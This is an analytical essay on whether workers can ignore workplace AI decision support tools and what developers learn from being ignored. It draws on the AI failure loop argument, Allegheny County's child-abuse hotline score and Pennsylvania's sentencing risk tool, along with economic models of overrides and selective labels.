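# Who can ignore a workplace AI tool, and what its developers learn from being ignored

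## The claim and the terms it uses

A decision support tool is software that advises a person who formally makes a decision. Its output may be a score, an alert, a prediction, a recommendation or suggested text. Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare agencies have all adopted such tools, but researchers who study workplaces keep finding that they do little for the people who have to work with them. One explanation is that developers have less reason to find out what workers need when those workers can't ignore a bad tool.

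Two workplaces in Pennsylvania illustrate the difference. In 2020 the state introduced a tool for judges to consult at sentencing. It computes a risk score, a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of a bad outcome, here a new conviction within three years of leaving prison. Instead of the score, judges see a small box on the sentencing form that reads "Additional Information" if the score is low or high, and "NA" if it falls in between. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges and found only two who looked at the box regularly. Neither could recall a case where it had changed their decision to order a background report on the defendant.

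Staff on Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline work with a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed 13 of these staff and watched most of them work. Several felt pressure not to disagree with the score "too often". They knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings to discuss how often staff had departed from the rule for the highest scores. Some said they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgement.

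### The argument

*AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) makes this contrast part of a general argument about who gets useful AI at work. The article appeared in *Big Data & Society* in 2026, and three of its five authors had also worked on the hotline study. The article discusses occupations whose expertise other people underrate, using social work, home health care and school teaching in the United States as examples.

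The claim is that judges and doctors can refuse a tool that does not help them because they have high status, meaning the prestige, pay and organisational power attached to an occupation. Their refusal makes the failure hard to miss, as when hospitals and universities spent decades and millions of dollars on systems that doctors then ignored. Researchers and developers who want the next system to succeed therefore have a reason to study what doctors need. Social workers, home care aides and teachers have less power to refuse, so a poor tool can stay in use without researchers or developers learning that it is poor. Lower-status workers do sometimes get rid of a poor tool, as some teachers have, but on this argument that is unlikely to change how developers build the next one.

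The result is what they call an AI failure loop, a cycle in which undervaluing workers' expertise produces bad tools, which lower the standing of that expertise further. They break it into six failure modes:

- Expertise misunderstanding: developers and managers start from a wrong idea of what the workers know and do.
- Managerial over worker needs: the design follows the organisation's targets at the workers' expense.
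- Design exclusion: developers leave the workers out, or rank their views below everyone else's.
- Inappropriate evaluation: the tests favour the software and put the workers at a disadvantage.
- Forced use: the workers lack the power to refuse the tool.
- Unwarranted blame: the workers take the blame for the tool's shortcomings and harms.

Forced use and unwarranted blame matter most for what developers learn. Forced use hides a tool's failure because people keep using it and the usage figures look good. With unwarranted blame, people can see the failure but attribute it to the wrong cause. If teachers abandon a tutoring system, the school district and the developer can conclude that the teachers were too old or too uninterested to use it. Complaints can be dismissed in a similar way. One hotline worker said that sending in feedback on a score had mostly brought back an explanation of why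 the score was right.

Status affects both whether a worker can refuse a tool and how other people interpret the refusal, and the argument could separate these effects more sharply. When a doctor ignores an alert, people doubt the alert, but when a teacher ignores a dashboard, they may only doubt the teacher. If that is right, letting lower-status workers decline a tool would not be enough to make its developer learn anything.

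### The evidence behind it

*AI Failure Loops in devalued work* (Kawakami, 2026), a post on the journal's blog, describes the article as a focused review of academic and grey literature (reports and other material from outside academic publishing), grounded in the team's own experience. Together, the authors had spent more than ten years on work that included field research in five US public agencies, interviews and design sessions with home care aides, and studies of tutoring software across hundreds of schools and classrooms. They chose the three occupations because they knew them, and developed the idea of the failure loop from patterns they noticed the occupations had in common.

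The article is therefore a good source of hypotheses but a weak test of them, because the cases that suggested the theory cannot also confirm it. It does not look for lower-status occupations where a tool worked out well, or review higher-status occupations in the same way. It gives judges a short paragraph and doctors part of a section. It says cautiously that developers "may have been more incentivized" to account for doctors' needs, citing a growing number of papers that document those needs or involve medical experts in design. Those papers show that researchers are paying attention to doctors, but not that doctors ended up with better tools. For judges, the article describes only the refusal and gives no example of a developer who came back to ask them what they wanted.

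One rival explanation is that medicine gets attention because it has plenty of money. The paper gives a partial answer: investors and governments have also put large sums into home care, but much of that money went into robots meant to take over aides' tasks, and very little into anything aides themselves could use. This also means that home care aides fit the argument only loosely, because their problem is more that hardly anyone designs tools for them than that employers force bad ones on them.

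An earlier, much shorter version of the idea appears in *AI Failure Loops in Feminized Labor*, an extended abstract by Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2024). There, clinicians who ignore decision support tools are simply an example of workplace AI failing. In the full article, the same behaviour prompts developers to do better. The evidence about doctors' behaviour is much the same in both, so the greater importance the full article gives it depends on the claim about incentives.

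The full article also makes two claims that are in tension. It says that social workers cannot simply refuse technology, yet its review of earlier research lists them alongside judges and radiologists as people who "frequently ignore" decision support tools. For social workers, it cites the hotline study in support of both claims, and that study does contain evidence for each. Some hotline workers told Kawakami and colleagues that the score never changed their recommendation, but one of them then changed a recommendation in front of the researchers after seeing a high score. Most likely, workers disregard the score in many cases and defer to it in others, particularly where somebody counts how often they depart from it.

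How much workers risk by departing from the tool is also uncertain. In the failure-loops article, Kawakami and colleagues write that workers feared for their jobs. The hotline study reports a milder fear, that managers would accuse them of not using the tool. Their employer, the county's human services department, says that call screeners "always maintain the discretion" to weigh the score as one part of a wider view of risk (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). "Compelled use" therefore fits better than the blunter "forced use", if it means that a rule, default or sanction makes departing from a tool difficult or risky for the worker. The difficulty and risk vary, and a worker can decide to accept them for the sake of a particular family.

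### Ways of ignoring a tool

When people say that workers "ignore" a tool, they may mean different behaviours, and a developer can learn more from some than from others.

An override is a worker's decision to depart from an output they have seen in a particular case. Overrides often leave a record. A hotline supervisor who wants to close a report with a score of 18 or more must follow a formal procedure and write down the reasons, which in principle gives the developer a file of disputed cases.

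Non-use means not consulting the tool at all, and it is harder to interpret. It can be deliberate. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) describes professional illustrators and other artists who tried to abstain from generative AI as a form of resistance, though some employers and clients forced it on them. Non-use can also come from ignorance. Several of the Pennsylvania judges asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared. A developer who saw only that judges were not using the tool could not tell whether to redesign it or to tell judges where to find the recommendation.

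In a workaround, the worker appears to comply while avoiding the tool's effect. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites research on warehouse workers who appeared to obey while playing "work games" that defeated the company's metrics. One hotline worker described holding back when entering the type of allegation if a fuller entry seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. Workarounds are the worst case for developer learning because the resulting data make the tool look successful.

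*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a mandate to use an AI tool at a large Chinese medical-device company. The company had built an AI assistant for its office, sales and research staff, but fewer than 15% of them tried it in the first month. It then required all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. It gave a formal warning to employees who missed the quota once and fined those who missed it repeatedly about 2% of average monthly pay. Use rose sharply, but 12% of the employees who used the assistant submitted exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

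Three months later, after branches reported that staff found the target too demanding, headquarters cut it to 100 without having looked at what people were typing. Some branches passed on the change at once and others held to the old target, which let the researchers compare them. The lower target reduced the number of queries by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up roughly 90% of the drop. Sales staff sold 7% more. In the failure-loop argument, developer learning means changing a tool, or the design of later tools, because an earlier deployment failed its users. Here the company learned something about its quota but the assistant stayed the same, so this was a change of management policy rather than developer learning.

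Finally, quitting means leaving the job. Workers who quit get away from the tool and take their knowledge of its faults with them. In occupations with high burnout rates, such as teaching and social work, an employer would struggle to trace any one departure to a piece of software.

### Status and the things that travel with it

Judges differ from hotline workers in more than status. A judge has legal authority over the sentence, while a call screener only makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides. Judges are also hard to replace and can disregard a tool without fearing for their jobs, and Pruss found no managers using this tool to check up on them. Any of these differences could explain why judges feel free to ignore a tool, and comparing the two groups cannot separate their effects because all of them give judges more freedom.

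Status is also hard to define. Kawakami and colleagues count nurses among the higher-status staff whom home-care technology tends to favour, but elsewhere in the same section they group nurses with home care aides as people for whom developers rarely design. Both may be true, since nurses rank above aides but below doctors, but then the claim that "higher-status workers can refuse" depends heavily on which workers are being compared.

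Monitoring is the easiest of these to separate from status. The medical-device company imposed its quota on sales and research staff but not on production workers, so having a desk job did not protect staff from being monitored. Monitoring also does not always push workers towards a tool. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour marketplace in which workers competing for contract extensions relied less on AI advice when a human-resources evaluator could see them doing so. They worried that relying on it would make them look unsure of their own judgement. The effect of monitoring seems to depend on what workers think the person watching wants to see.

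The evidence here on being hard to replace is only opinion. In the speculative workshops behind *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), managers and workers expected that anyone who openly refused to deal with an AI stand-in for their manager would probably lose their position, except in industries where talent is scarce. If they are right, a low-prestige worker in a tight labour market could refuse more safely than a well-regarded one whom the employer could replace within a week.

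These explanations predict different things. If legal authority is the deciding factor, a modestly paid official with the final say should override a tool about as freely as a judge does. If monitoring is the deciding factor, well-paid professionals should start to comply, or pretend to, as soon as someone tracks their use. Testing the explanations requires finding cases where status, authority, security and monitoring don't all go together, and asking the same five questions about each.

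1. Who chose the tool, and who paid for it? The buyer, meaning the organisation that selects and pays for a tool, is often not the user who has to work with it, and the developer's income depends on the buyer. In a survey of more than 18,000 US workers, Gallup found that 12% had a lot of influence over the adoption of new technology at work and another 25% had some, while 71% thought that they and their coworkers should have at least some.

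2. What do the rules allow? This covers the written position: whether the tool is advisory, who may override it, and what procedure they have to follow.

3. How often do workers depart from it? Logged decisions are better evidence than interviews, as the hotline worker who changed a recommendation shows. Even logs can mislead where workarounds are common.

4. What does departing cost them? The price may be ten minutes of paperwork, an awkward meeting, a fine or a job. Workers act on the cost they expect, which may be higher than anything in the written rules.

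5. What did the developer change afterwards, and why? The reason matters because developers also respond to pressure from people who never use the tool. An early version of the Pennsylvania sentencing tool did show judges a risk score. The state commission that built it removed the score after years of hostile public testimony, before any judge had had the chance to ignore it.

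## How being ignored can change what a developer builds

Kawakami and colleagues write that workers who can ignore a tool create "natural incentives" for its developers, but don't explain how. Being ignored can plausibly cost a developer money, and it can also show the developer where the tool goes wrong. Either can happen without the other. A developer can lose a contract because its tool goes unused, without anyone finding out what was wrong with it. A developer can also leave records of workers' overrides unread because its contract is safe.

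### Money

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when a firm or organisation serves people badly, they can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose. A firm takes a complaint more seriously from someone who could leave, but people who can leave easily may not bother to complain.

People with few alternatives may still complain. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) model complaints, or "voice", as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers. Their model predicts more voice in concentrated markets, where customers have few alternatives, and they test this prediction on tweets to major US airlines. Unlike an airline's customers, however, a hotline worker who complains about a risk score pays the developer nothing.

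When someone else buys workers' tools, the workers' refusal to use one puts financial pressure on its developer only if it changes what the buyer does. Separating the buyer from the user also weakens the market for better tools, because a tool designed around workers' needs still has to appeal to the buyer.

Much depends on the buyer. In an invented example, a developer has a $1,000,000 contract up for renewal. Its tool is bad, and repairing it would cost $200,000. The buyer renews if usage is high.

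If use is voluntary, workers ignore the bad tool, so usage is low and the developer loses the contract unless it repairs the tool. If use is compelled, usage is high with or without the repair, so the developer makes more money by leaving the tool alone. That changes only if the harm might reach the buyer by some other route and end the contract, which happens with probability *q*.

| | Developer's return with the repair | Developer's return without it |
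|---|---|---|
| Voluntary use | $800,000 | $0 |
| Compelled use, harm stays hidden | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Compelled use, harm may reach the buyer | $800,000 | $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*) |

The repair pays for itself when $1,000,000 × *q* is more than $200,000, that is, when *q* is above 0.2. More generally, it pays for itself when it raises the chance of renewal by more than its cost divided by the contract's value.

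The example treats the whole renewal as profit and assumes the repair is certain to work. If only half of the renewal were profit, *q* would have to exceed 0.4. If the repair would protect three renewals at once, a *q* of about 0.07 would be enough.

Harm can reach a buyer in several ways:

- Outcome measures. A school district that tracks test results may notice a bad tutoring system, though it may also put the results down to a bad year.
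- Staff turnover. Replacing people is expensive, though the cause is hard to trace.
- Lawsuits. These usually come long after the harm, and only where somebody has grounds to sue and can afford to.
- The press. Journalists can embarrass a public agency quickly, but they need a story that outsiders will care about.
- Regulators. They can demand changes from a buyer who is perfectly happy with the tool, if they have the authority and the staff to look.

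Most of these routes work better for harm to clients than for harm to workers. A wrongly investigated family may find a lawyer or a reporter. The buyer is likely to learn about extra typing, or an hour a week spent correcting a tool's mistakes, only through turnover or through complaints that a manager chooses to pass on. If so, *q* will be smallest for the faults that bother workers most.

Voluntary use does not guarantee a repair either. If the repair cost $1,200,000, the developer would give up the contract instead. And if the buyer renews because a law requires the tool, or because cancelling it would be embarrassing, the developer has as little reason to make the repair as it would if workers had to use the tool.

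### Information

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and that its users override 80 of the wrong ones and 50 of the right ones. At half an hour a case, a developer can review those 130 overrides in 65 hours and find 80 errors. If nobody overrides anything, the developer has to audit outputs at random. Since one in ten is wrong, finding 80 errors takes about 800 cases, or 400 hours. A developer with a safe contract has little reason to pay for that much reviewing.

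The saving depends on workers being able to tell bad outputs from good ones. Here they override 80% of the wrong outputs and fewer than 6% of the right ones. If they overrode both at the same rate, for example out of irritation, their disagreements would be no more useful than a random sample of outputs. A developer who reads only the disagreements will also miss the other 20 wrong outputs, which are among the 870 that workers accepted.

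Non-use gives a developer much less information. Exit has the same weakness in Hirschman's scheme. *Models of Man and Models of Policy* says its signals may be "ambiguous", while voice is "rich in information". When workers stop using a tool, the problem may not be its predictions. *2-Step Agent* (2026) models a person who revises their beliefs after seeing an AI prediction. It shows that well-calibrated predictions, whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, can still lead to worse outcomes if the person started from a mistaken belief. In that case, a developer who responded by retraining the model would not be addressing the cause.

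Overrides can also be mistaken, as 50 of the 130 are in the example. One way to check is to compare people's record with the algorithm's. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) tests whether the algorithm could catch more true cases than a person without raising more false alarms. If so, the algorithm does better on average, though the person may still be right in a particular case. The method is less suitable where people make only a few decisions of a type, so rare overrides are especially hard to judge.

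### Outcomes that nobody sees

Reviewing disagreements also requires a way to tell who was right. Often there isn't one, because people see only the outcome of the option they chose. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A bail risk tool predicts whether a defendant would turn up in court or commit another crime if released, but if a judge detains the defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

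Later events can reveal mistakes in only some overrides. If a tool advises detention and the judge releases the defendant, a missed court date can show that the judge was wrong, but if the tool advises release and the judge detains the defendant, no later event can show who was right.

A developer who estimates the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom judges released may get them wrong, because, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out, judges probably act on information that isn't in the data. Two defendants with identical records may have seemed different in the courtroom. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses missing outcomes and missing information together and, for some ways of counting errors, can only narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single figure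 requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded details, the decision-maker's choice was unrelated to the outcome, which is false if workers know useful things that the data leave out.

Child-abuse hotlines have the same problem, since the outcome is visible only in cases that staff choose to investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using experts' decisions as extra evidence, based on how consistent those decisions are. In simulations, this approach did best in every scenario except the one the paper identifies as its failure mode. But consistency is evidence only if the experts reached their decisions independently. If a rule pushes all of them towards the tool's score, a developer who trains the tool on their agreement is training it on its own output.

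### Can users tell whether the tool is better than they are?

Even someone who works with a tool every day may never find out whether it is better than they are, as de Véricourt and Gurkan show in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). In their model, a person supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The person starts with a belief about whether the machine is better and revises it as evidence comes in, but checks whether the machine was right only after deciding to act. If a doctor does no biopsy, the doctor learns nothing about the machine from that case.

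How well a doctor learns depends on how independently they decide. A doctor who decides alone, while tracking what the machine would have advised, always learns the truth eventually.

A doctor who never overrides the machine may not learn how good it is, because that doctor biopsies only the patients it flags. The doctor's trust rises with each confirmed case and falls with each false alarm. Even a good machine raises enough false alarms to destroy that trust when the disease is rare, and even a poor one is right often enough to earn it when the disease is common.

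Suppose the better machine catches 90% of true cases and flags 10% of healthy patients, while the worse one catches 70% and flags 30%. With these invented rates, the paper's formula implies that if fewer than about 33% of patients have the disease, a doctor who never overrides the machine will end up convinced it is the worse one, even if it is the better one. If more than about 65% have the disease, the doctor will end up convinced that even the worse machine is the better one.

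Letting the doctor override the machine helps only partly. If the machine is better and the disease is rare, the doctor hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never giving up on it. The doctor may still come to trust a worse machine wrongly when the disease is common, though this is no longer certain. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both authors work, stressed when it announced the research that persistent overriding need not come from a dislike of machines.

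Although the model is about what users learn, developers could apply it by running a tool while workers make decisions without seeing its output, then comparing the results. The selective labels problem would remain, but the tool would no longer influence which outcomes developers could observe. Such a trial would not depend on workers being able to refuse the tool, but it would require a developer with a reason to run it and a buyer willing to wait.

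### When departing from the advice is costly

Compelled use reduces the number of overrides and changes which ones remain. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) provides a model that can be used to work out the effect. In the model, a designer builds a tool that recommends either a safe option, detaining a defendant, or a risky one, releasing them. A judge sees the recommendation, adds private information and decides.

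Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble does some amount of harm, *a*, and releasing someone who then offends or misses court does another amount, *b*. A judge who only wants to minimize expected harm releases a defendant whose risk is at or below *a* / (*a* + *b*).

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, *d*, which the judge bears only if a release goes badly after the tool advised detention. When the tool advises detention, the cut-off therefore falls to *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*). If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *d* is 2, it drops from 50% to 25%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% after considering the tool's advice would have released the defendant but now detains them.

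Their simplest example makes it possible to count the consequences. The judge and the tool each have a separate piece of evidence, represented by a random number between 0 and 1, and the release would go badly if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The tool advises detention when its own number is above one half. With the costs above, their formulas give these results for 1,600 cases in which the tool advises detention and is wrong in 400:

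| | No personal cost | Personal cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Times the judge overrides | 400 | 200 |
| Correct overrides | 300 | 175 |
| Mistaken overrides | 100 | 25 |
| Wrong advice the judge follows | 100 | 225 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 250 |

A manager who saw the override rate fall by half might conclude that the tool had improved. The remaining overrides would also look more accurate, with 87.5% correct instead of 75%, because the judge now departs from the advice only when fairly sure. But the total number of mistakes has risen by a quarter, and the developer no longer learns about 125 of the 300 errors that overrides would have revealed. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, the personal consequences of overriding make decisions so much worse that people do better with no recommendation.

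The penalty may come from audits, fear of blame or a general tendency to feel losses more than gains. It is often heavier for one kind of mistake than for another. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a malpractice suit, and a judge who detains a harmless defendant may escape scrutiny because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released.

These examples complicate the argument about status because the model was built around judges and doctors, who are supposed to be able to ignore a tool freely. High status may reduce the personal consequences of departing from advice, but the model gives no reason to assume it removes them.

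The model implies that if workers are afraid to go against a particular recommendation, designers should usually have the tool make it less often. The tool can also return "don't know" in uncertain cases, or withhold risk scores in the middle of the range, so that workers can use their own judgement without risking a penalty for overriding it. If workers face no penalty for deciding after a "don't know", some version of the tool will do at least as well as the person or the machine alone. If there were no penalty for overriding the tool, hiding a score would only throw away information.

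These remedies come from a model in which the designer already knows how the worker's private information relates to the outcome and how much the worker fears departing from the advice. According to the failure-loop account, developers of tools for lower-status workers have not learned either, which makes the remedies hard to apply in practice. The buyer could also reduce that fear directly, for example by no longer counting how often workers disagree with the tool.

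*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) starts from the opposite default. Its method keeps a person's unaided decision unless the evidence indicates that following the AI would lower the loss even in the worst case. This requires evidence about what people decide without the tool, which is hard to collect once everyone has to use it.

### What would count against the claim

If silent trials, random audits, complaints or demands from buyers regularly led developers to improve tools that workers had to use, the freedom to refuse would matter much less than the failure-loop argument suggests.

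The argument would also be weaker if users ignored tools for years and nothing improved. A developer who drops a product because users ignored it has responded to them, but has not necessarily learned anything.

A single case of either kind would not refute a claim about what is more likely. A repair that followed a refusal would not confirm the claim either if a lawsuit in the same month could have prompted the repair. Contract size also matters. If the renewal in the invented example were worth $10,000,000 instead of $1,000,000, the $200,000 repair would pay for itself once *q* exceeded 0.02, even if users had no choice. A fair test therefore has to compare tools whose buyers have similar amounts to spend.

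## Judges and Pennsylvania's sentencing risk tool

Pennsylvania's judges paid almost no attention to the risk tool that the state introduced for them in July 2020. If developers can learn from being ignored, they should be able to learn from judges, who have high status and the last word on a sentence. But this developer had done nearly all its redesigning before then, to satisfy people who would never use the tool, and the changes helped to make it useless to judges.

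### Nine years of drafts

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, the state agency that writes Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, developed the tool. In 2010 the legislature ordered the commission to adopt a risk assessment for judges. Lawmakers hoped to curb a rising prison population by finding other punishments for people who posed no threat to public safety, according to the Associated Press's *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The law left open whether the tool would estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend or just tell the judge when to get a fuller report.

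The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published five drafts of its risk tool between 2015 and 2019. The third, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), would have required judges to consider a summary of each defendant's risk. The version the Commission adopted in September 2019 gave judges much less information about that risk.

| | Draft of April 2018 | Version adopted in 2019 |
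|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | Risk factors, score, risk category and reoffending rates | "Additional Information" or "NA" |
| Number of risk scales | Ten | One |
| What counts as reoffending | Mainly a new arrest | A new arrest that leads to a conviction |
| Share of defendants rated high risk | About 16% | About 4% |

Most of the pressure for these changes came from outside the judiciary. Pruss reports that the Commission received more than 100 testimonies between 2017 and 2019, nearly all hostile, from civil liberties groups, academics and community organisations. *Revisions to the Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) was the third set of comments in 14 months from the AI Now Institute, a research group. The main complaint was that police arrest Black people disproportionately, so a tool built on criminal records would carry that bias into sentencing. Goldrosen and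 Strange (2025) found in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that witnesses also worried about gender discrimination and due process. These objections were made on behalf of defendants, and a tool could meet all of them without helping judges.

Two outside reviews shaped the final version of the tool, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing responded to both in its fifth draft, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019). A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University found that 48% of the people the tool classed as high risk did not reoffend, while only 16% of those it classed as low risk did. They advised the Commission to use the tool only to identify low-risk defendants. The Commission refused, arguing that the tool had correctly identified 77% of the people who reoffended. Both sides' figures come from a table that splits the sample in half, so its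 "high-risk" group is far larger than the one the tool would have flagged. The Commission did drop a separate scale for crimes against people and raise the score a defendant needed to count as high risk.

The second review came from the Pennsylvania Bar Association, whose delegates voted unanimously against the tool. They suggested it could be salvaged if county probation offices prepared a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background without waiting for a judge to order one, and if judges never saw the risk result. The Commission hid the risk result but still left it to judges to request the report.

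The fifth draft would have printed "RNR Report Recommended" on the sentencing form. An RNR report covers a person's risk, needs (such as drug treatment) and likely response to different programmes. The Commission's executive director, Mark Bergstrom, told a hearing that people had objected to the earlier risk summary because "it leads to labeling", as WITF reported in *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019). But county probation offices, which would have had to write the new reports, complained that they were already overloaded. Two weeks later the Commission adopted the tool by 7 votes to 2, and the note now recommended only "additional information".

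Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia campaigner, told Technical.ly that the vote was a defeat but that years of advocacy had made the tool "considerably less damaging". By her standard, the Commission had learned a good deal, but from advocates rather than judges.

### What judges made of it

Under the fifth draft's thresholds, about 18% of defendants would count as low risk and 4% as high risk. Both groups get the same note, so a judge can't tell which group a defendant is in. One judge told Pruss that the note might make a defendant seem dangerous because people know it comes from a risk tool, but roughly four in five defendants who get it would be low risk.

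Following the advice can also hurt the defendants whom the legislature wanted to help. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence may spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone in jail for another eight weeks on a computer program's recommendation.

Pruss reports interviewing 23 people, including probation officers and Commission staff as well as the 15 judges. She blames the tool's failure on three features of the organisations around it. The first is that each county had its own settled habits. Some judges ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half the judges found the reports unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the state's most populous counties, the reports often contain only what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. Even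 if the tool had led judges to order more reports, it might not have affected sentences.

Her second cause is the redesign under public pressure, and her third is poor communication. The Commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. One judge could not believe that the county was using such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview.

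Distrust of algorithms played a smaller part. Judges raised concerns about bias and about reducing people to numbers, but usually later in the conversation, and a slight majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. One self-described "cheerleader" for such tools preferred a more detailed one that the county's probation office already used. More than half of the judges wanted different information at sentencing, such as evidence on how various sentences affect reoffending or an explanation of how the tool arrived at its result. One said the form would be better if it used the words "high, moderate, or low". An earlier draft had included this rating, but the Commission removed it.

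Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, a small sample. Those who agreed to talk probably knew more about the tool than most, and some who declined said they knew too little about it, so the interviews may understate how widely judges ignored it. Pruss also discloses that she has taken part in campaigns against this kind of technology. However, the Commission's own 2021 analysis also supports her main finding. It found that judges had not changed how often they ordered reports and that the tool had made no difference to sentences.

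A judge chaired the Commission, and the state trial judges' conference was entitled to testify. Judges therefore had a much stronger position than the social workers and home care aides Kawakami and colleagues describe. But including high-status users did not ensure that anyone asked them how they worked, and the final design rested on an assumption about judges' habits that a few interviews were enough to discredit.

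### Free to ignore, with no sale at stake

The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* state that a court "shall use" the tool. But the software generates the note automatically, and a judge has to consider the additional information only if the tool recommends it and somebody provides it. A judge who never orders a report therefore has no such duty, and the standards set no penalty for not ordering one.

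Judges must record on the sentencing form whether they received and considered the information, and the form goes to the Commission electronically. The Commission can therefore see how often judges act on its advice, but no manager was using the tool to monitor them.

The law also protects judges' discretion. The best-known ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by considering his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner keeps its workings secret. The court upheld the sentence but held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The court also required a judge who considers a score to give independent reasons for the sentence. Under that rule, a judge must justify relying on a score but not disregarding it, the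 reverse of the Allegheny County hotline's rule for very high scores.

*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. Pennsylvania's Superior Court has held, in a passage that the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing quoted in 2018, that it should not disturb the discretion of a judge whom a pre-sentence report has "fully informed". The holding could give judges a reason to order reports, which help protect their sentences on appeal, but it gives them no reason to use a risk tool to decide when to order one.

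The Commission thus had most of what a developer needs in order to learn from being ignored. It knew that judges weren't ordering more reports, and it could have asked them why. But it had nothing to lose. The legislature had required the tool, and no court could cancel it. Unlike the developer with the invented contract, the Commission was sure of renewal whether or not it fixed the tool, so it would have gained nothing from even an inexpensive repair. Harm was also unlikely to force a repair, because a text box that nobody reads doesn't injure anyone whom a lawyer or reporter could find.

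The tool would also have been hard to fix. Showing judges the risk category would have brought back the feature that objectors had spent years getting removed. Making the reports more useful would have cost money, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing estimated that its fifth draft would recommend reports in about 9,750 cases a year. The commission had asked the public whether the launch should depend on funding for the reports, but the tool went live without any extra money for probation offices.

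Since the launch, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing has mostly done what the rules require. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* calls for an analysis of the tool's impact after the first year and a revalidation every three years. The 2021 analysis that found no effect matches the first requirement, and the Commission lists a revalidation report among its publications. Revalidating a risk scale ordinarily means checking that its scores still predict reoffending, so a tool can pass even if no judge looks at it.

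Two bills to repeal the mandate for the tool failed to become law, and the mandate was still in FindLaw's text of the state's statutes in January 2025. In December 2024, the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general* still provided for the same output, an "additional information" note with no risk category shown.

Developers can also apply what they learn to later tools, and the Commission has worked on another one. A 2018 law told it to choose a model risk assessment for domestic violence cases before trial, which the head of each county court may adopt or not. According to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, it picked an existing Canadian instrument in March 2020, four months before the sentencing tool took effect, and renewed that choice in 2023 after reviewing newer studies of how well such instruments predict. The 2020 choice cannot have been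 a response to judges ignoring the sentencing tool, because it came first. The decision to make adoption optional cannot have been the Commission's response either, because the legislature made it.

By late 2024, judges, a high-status profession, had been indifferent to the tool for more than four years, with no visible change in the information it gave them. This is evidence against the simple claim that tools improve when powerful users refuse to use them. It is weaker evidence against the claim that tools improve when refusal loses the developer money, since the Commission was not selling anything.

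### When judges see a score and reject it

Pennsylvania's judges rarely looked at the note, so their behaviour provides little evidence about whether they would have been right to override a more informative tool. Most of the evidence on that question comes from bail decisions, where many judges see a score and a recommendation.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a US city where judges could overrule an algorithm's advice on release. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the economics institute that circulated the paper.

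To see whether this discretion helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how the 70% the algorithm rated safest would have behaved. They used the court's random assignment of cases to judges to get around the selective labels problem. On average, pretrial misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher among the defendants judges released than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

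The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience but made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as whether a defendant was misusing drugs or could afford bail. The weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and unrelated events swayed them more. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

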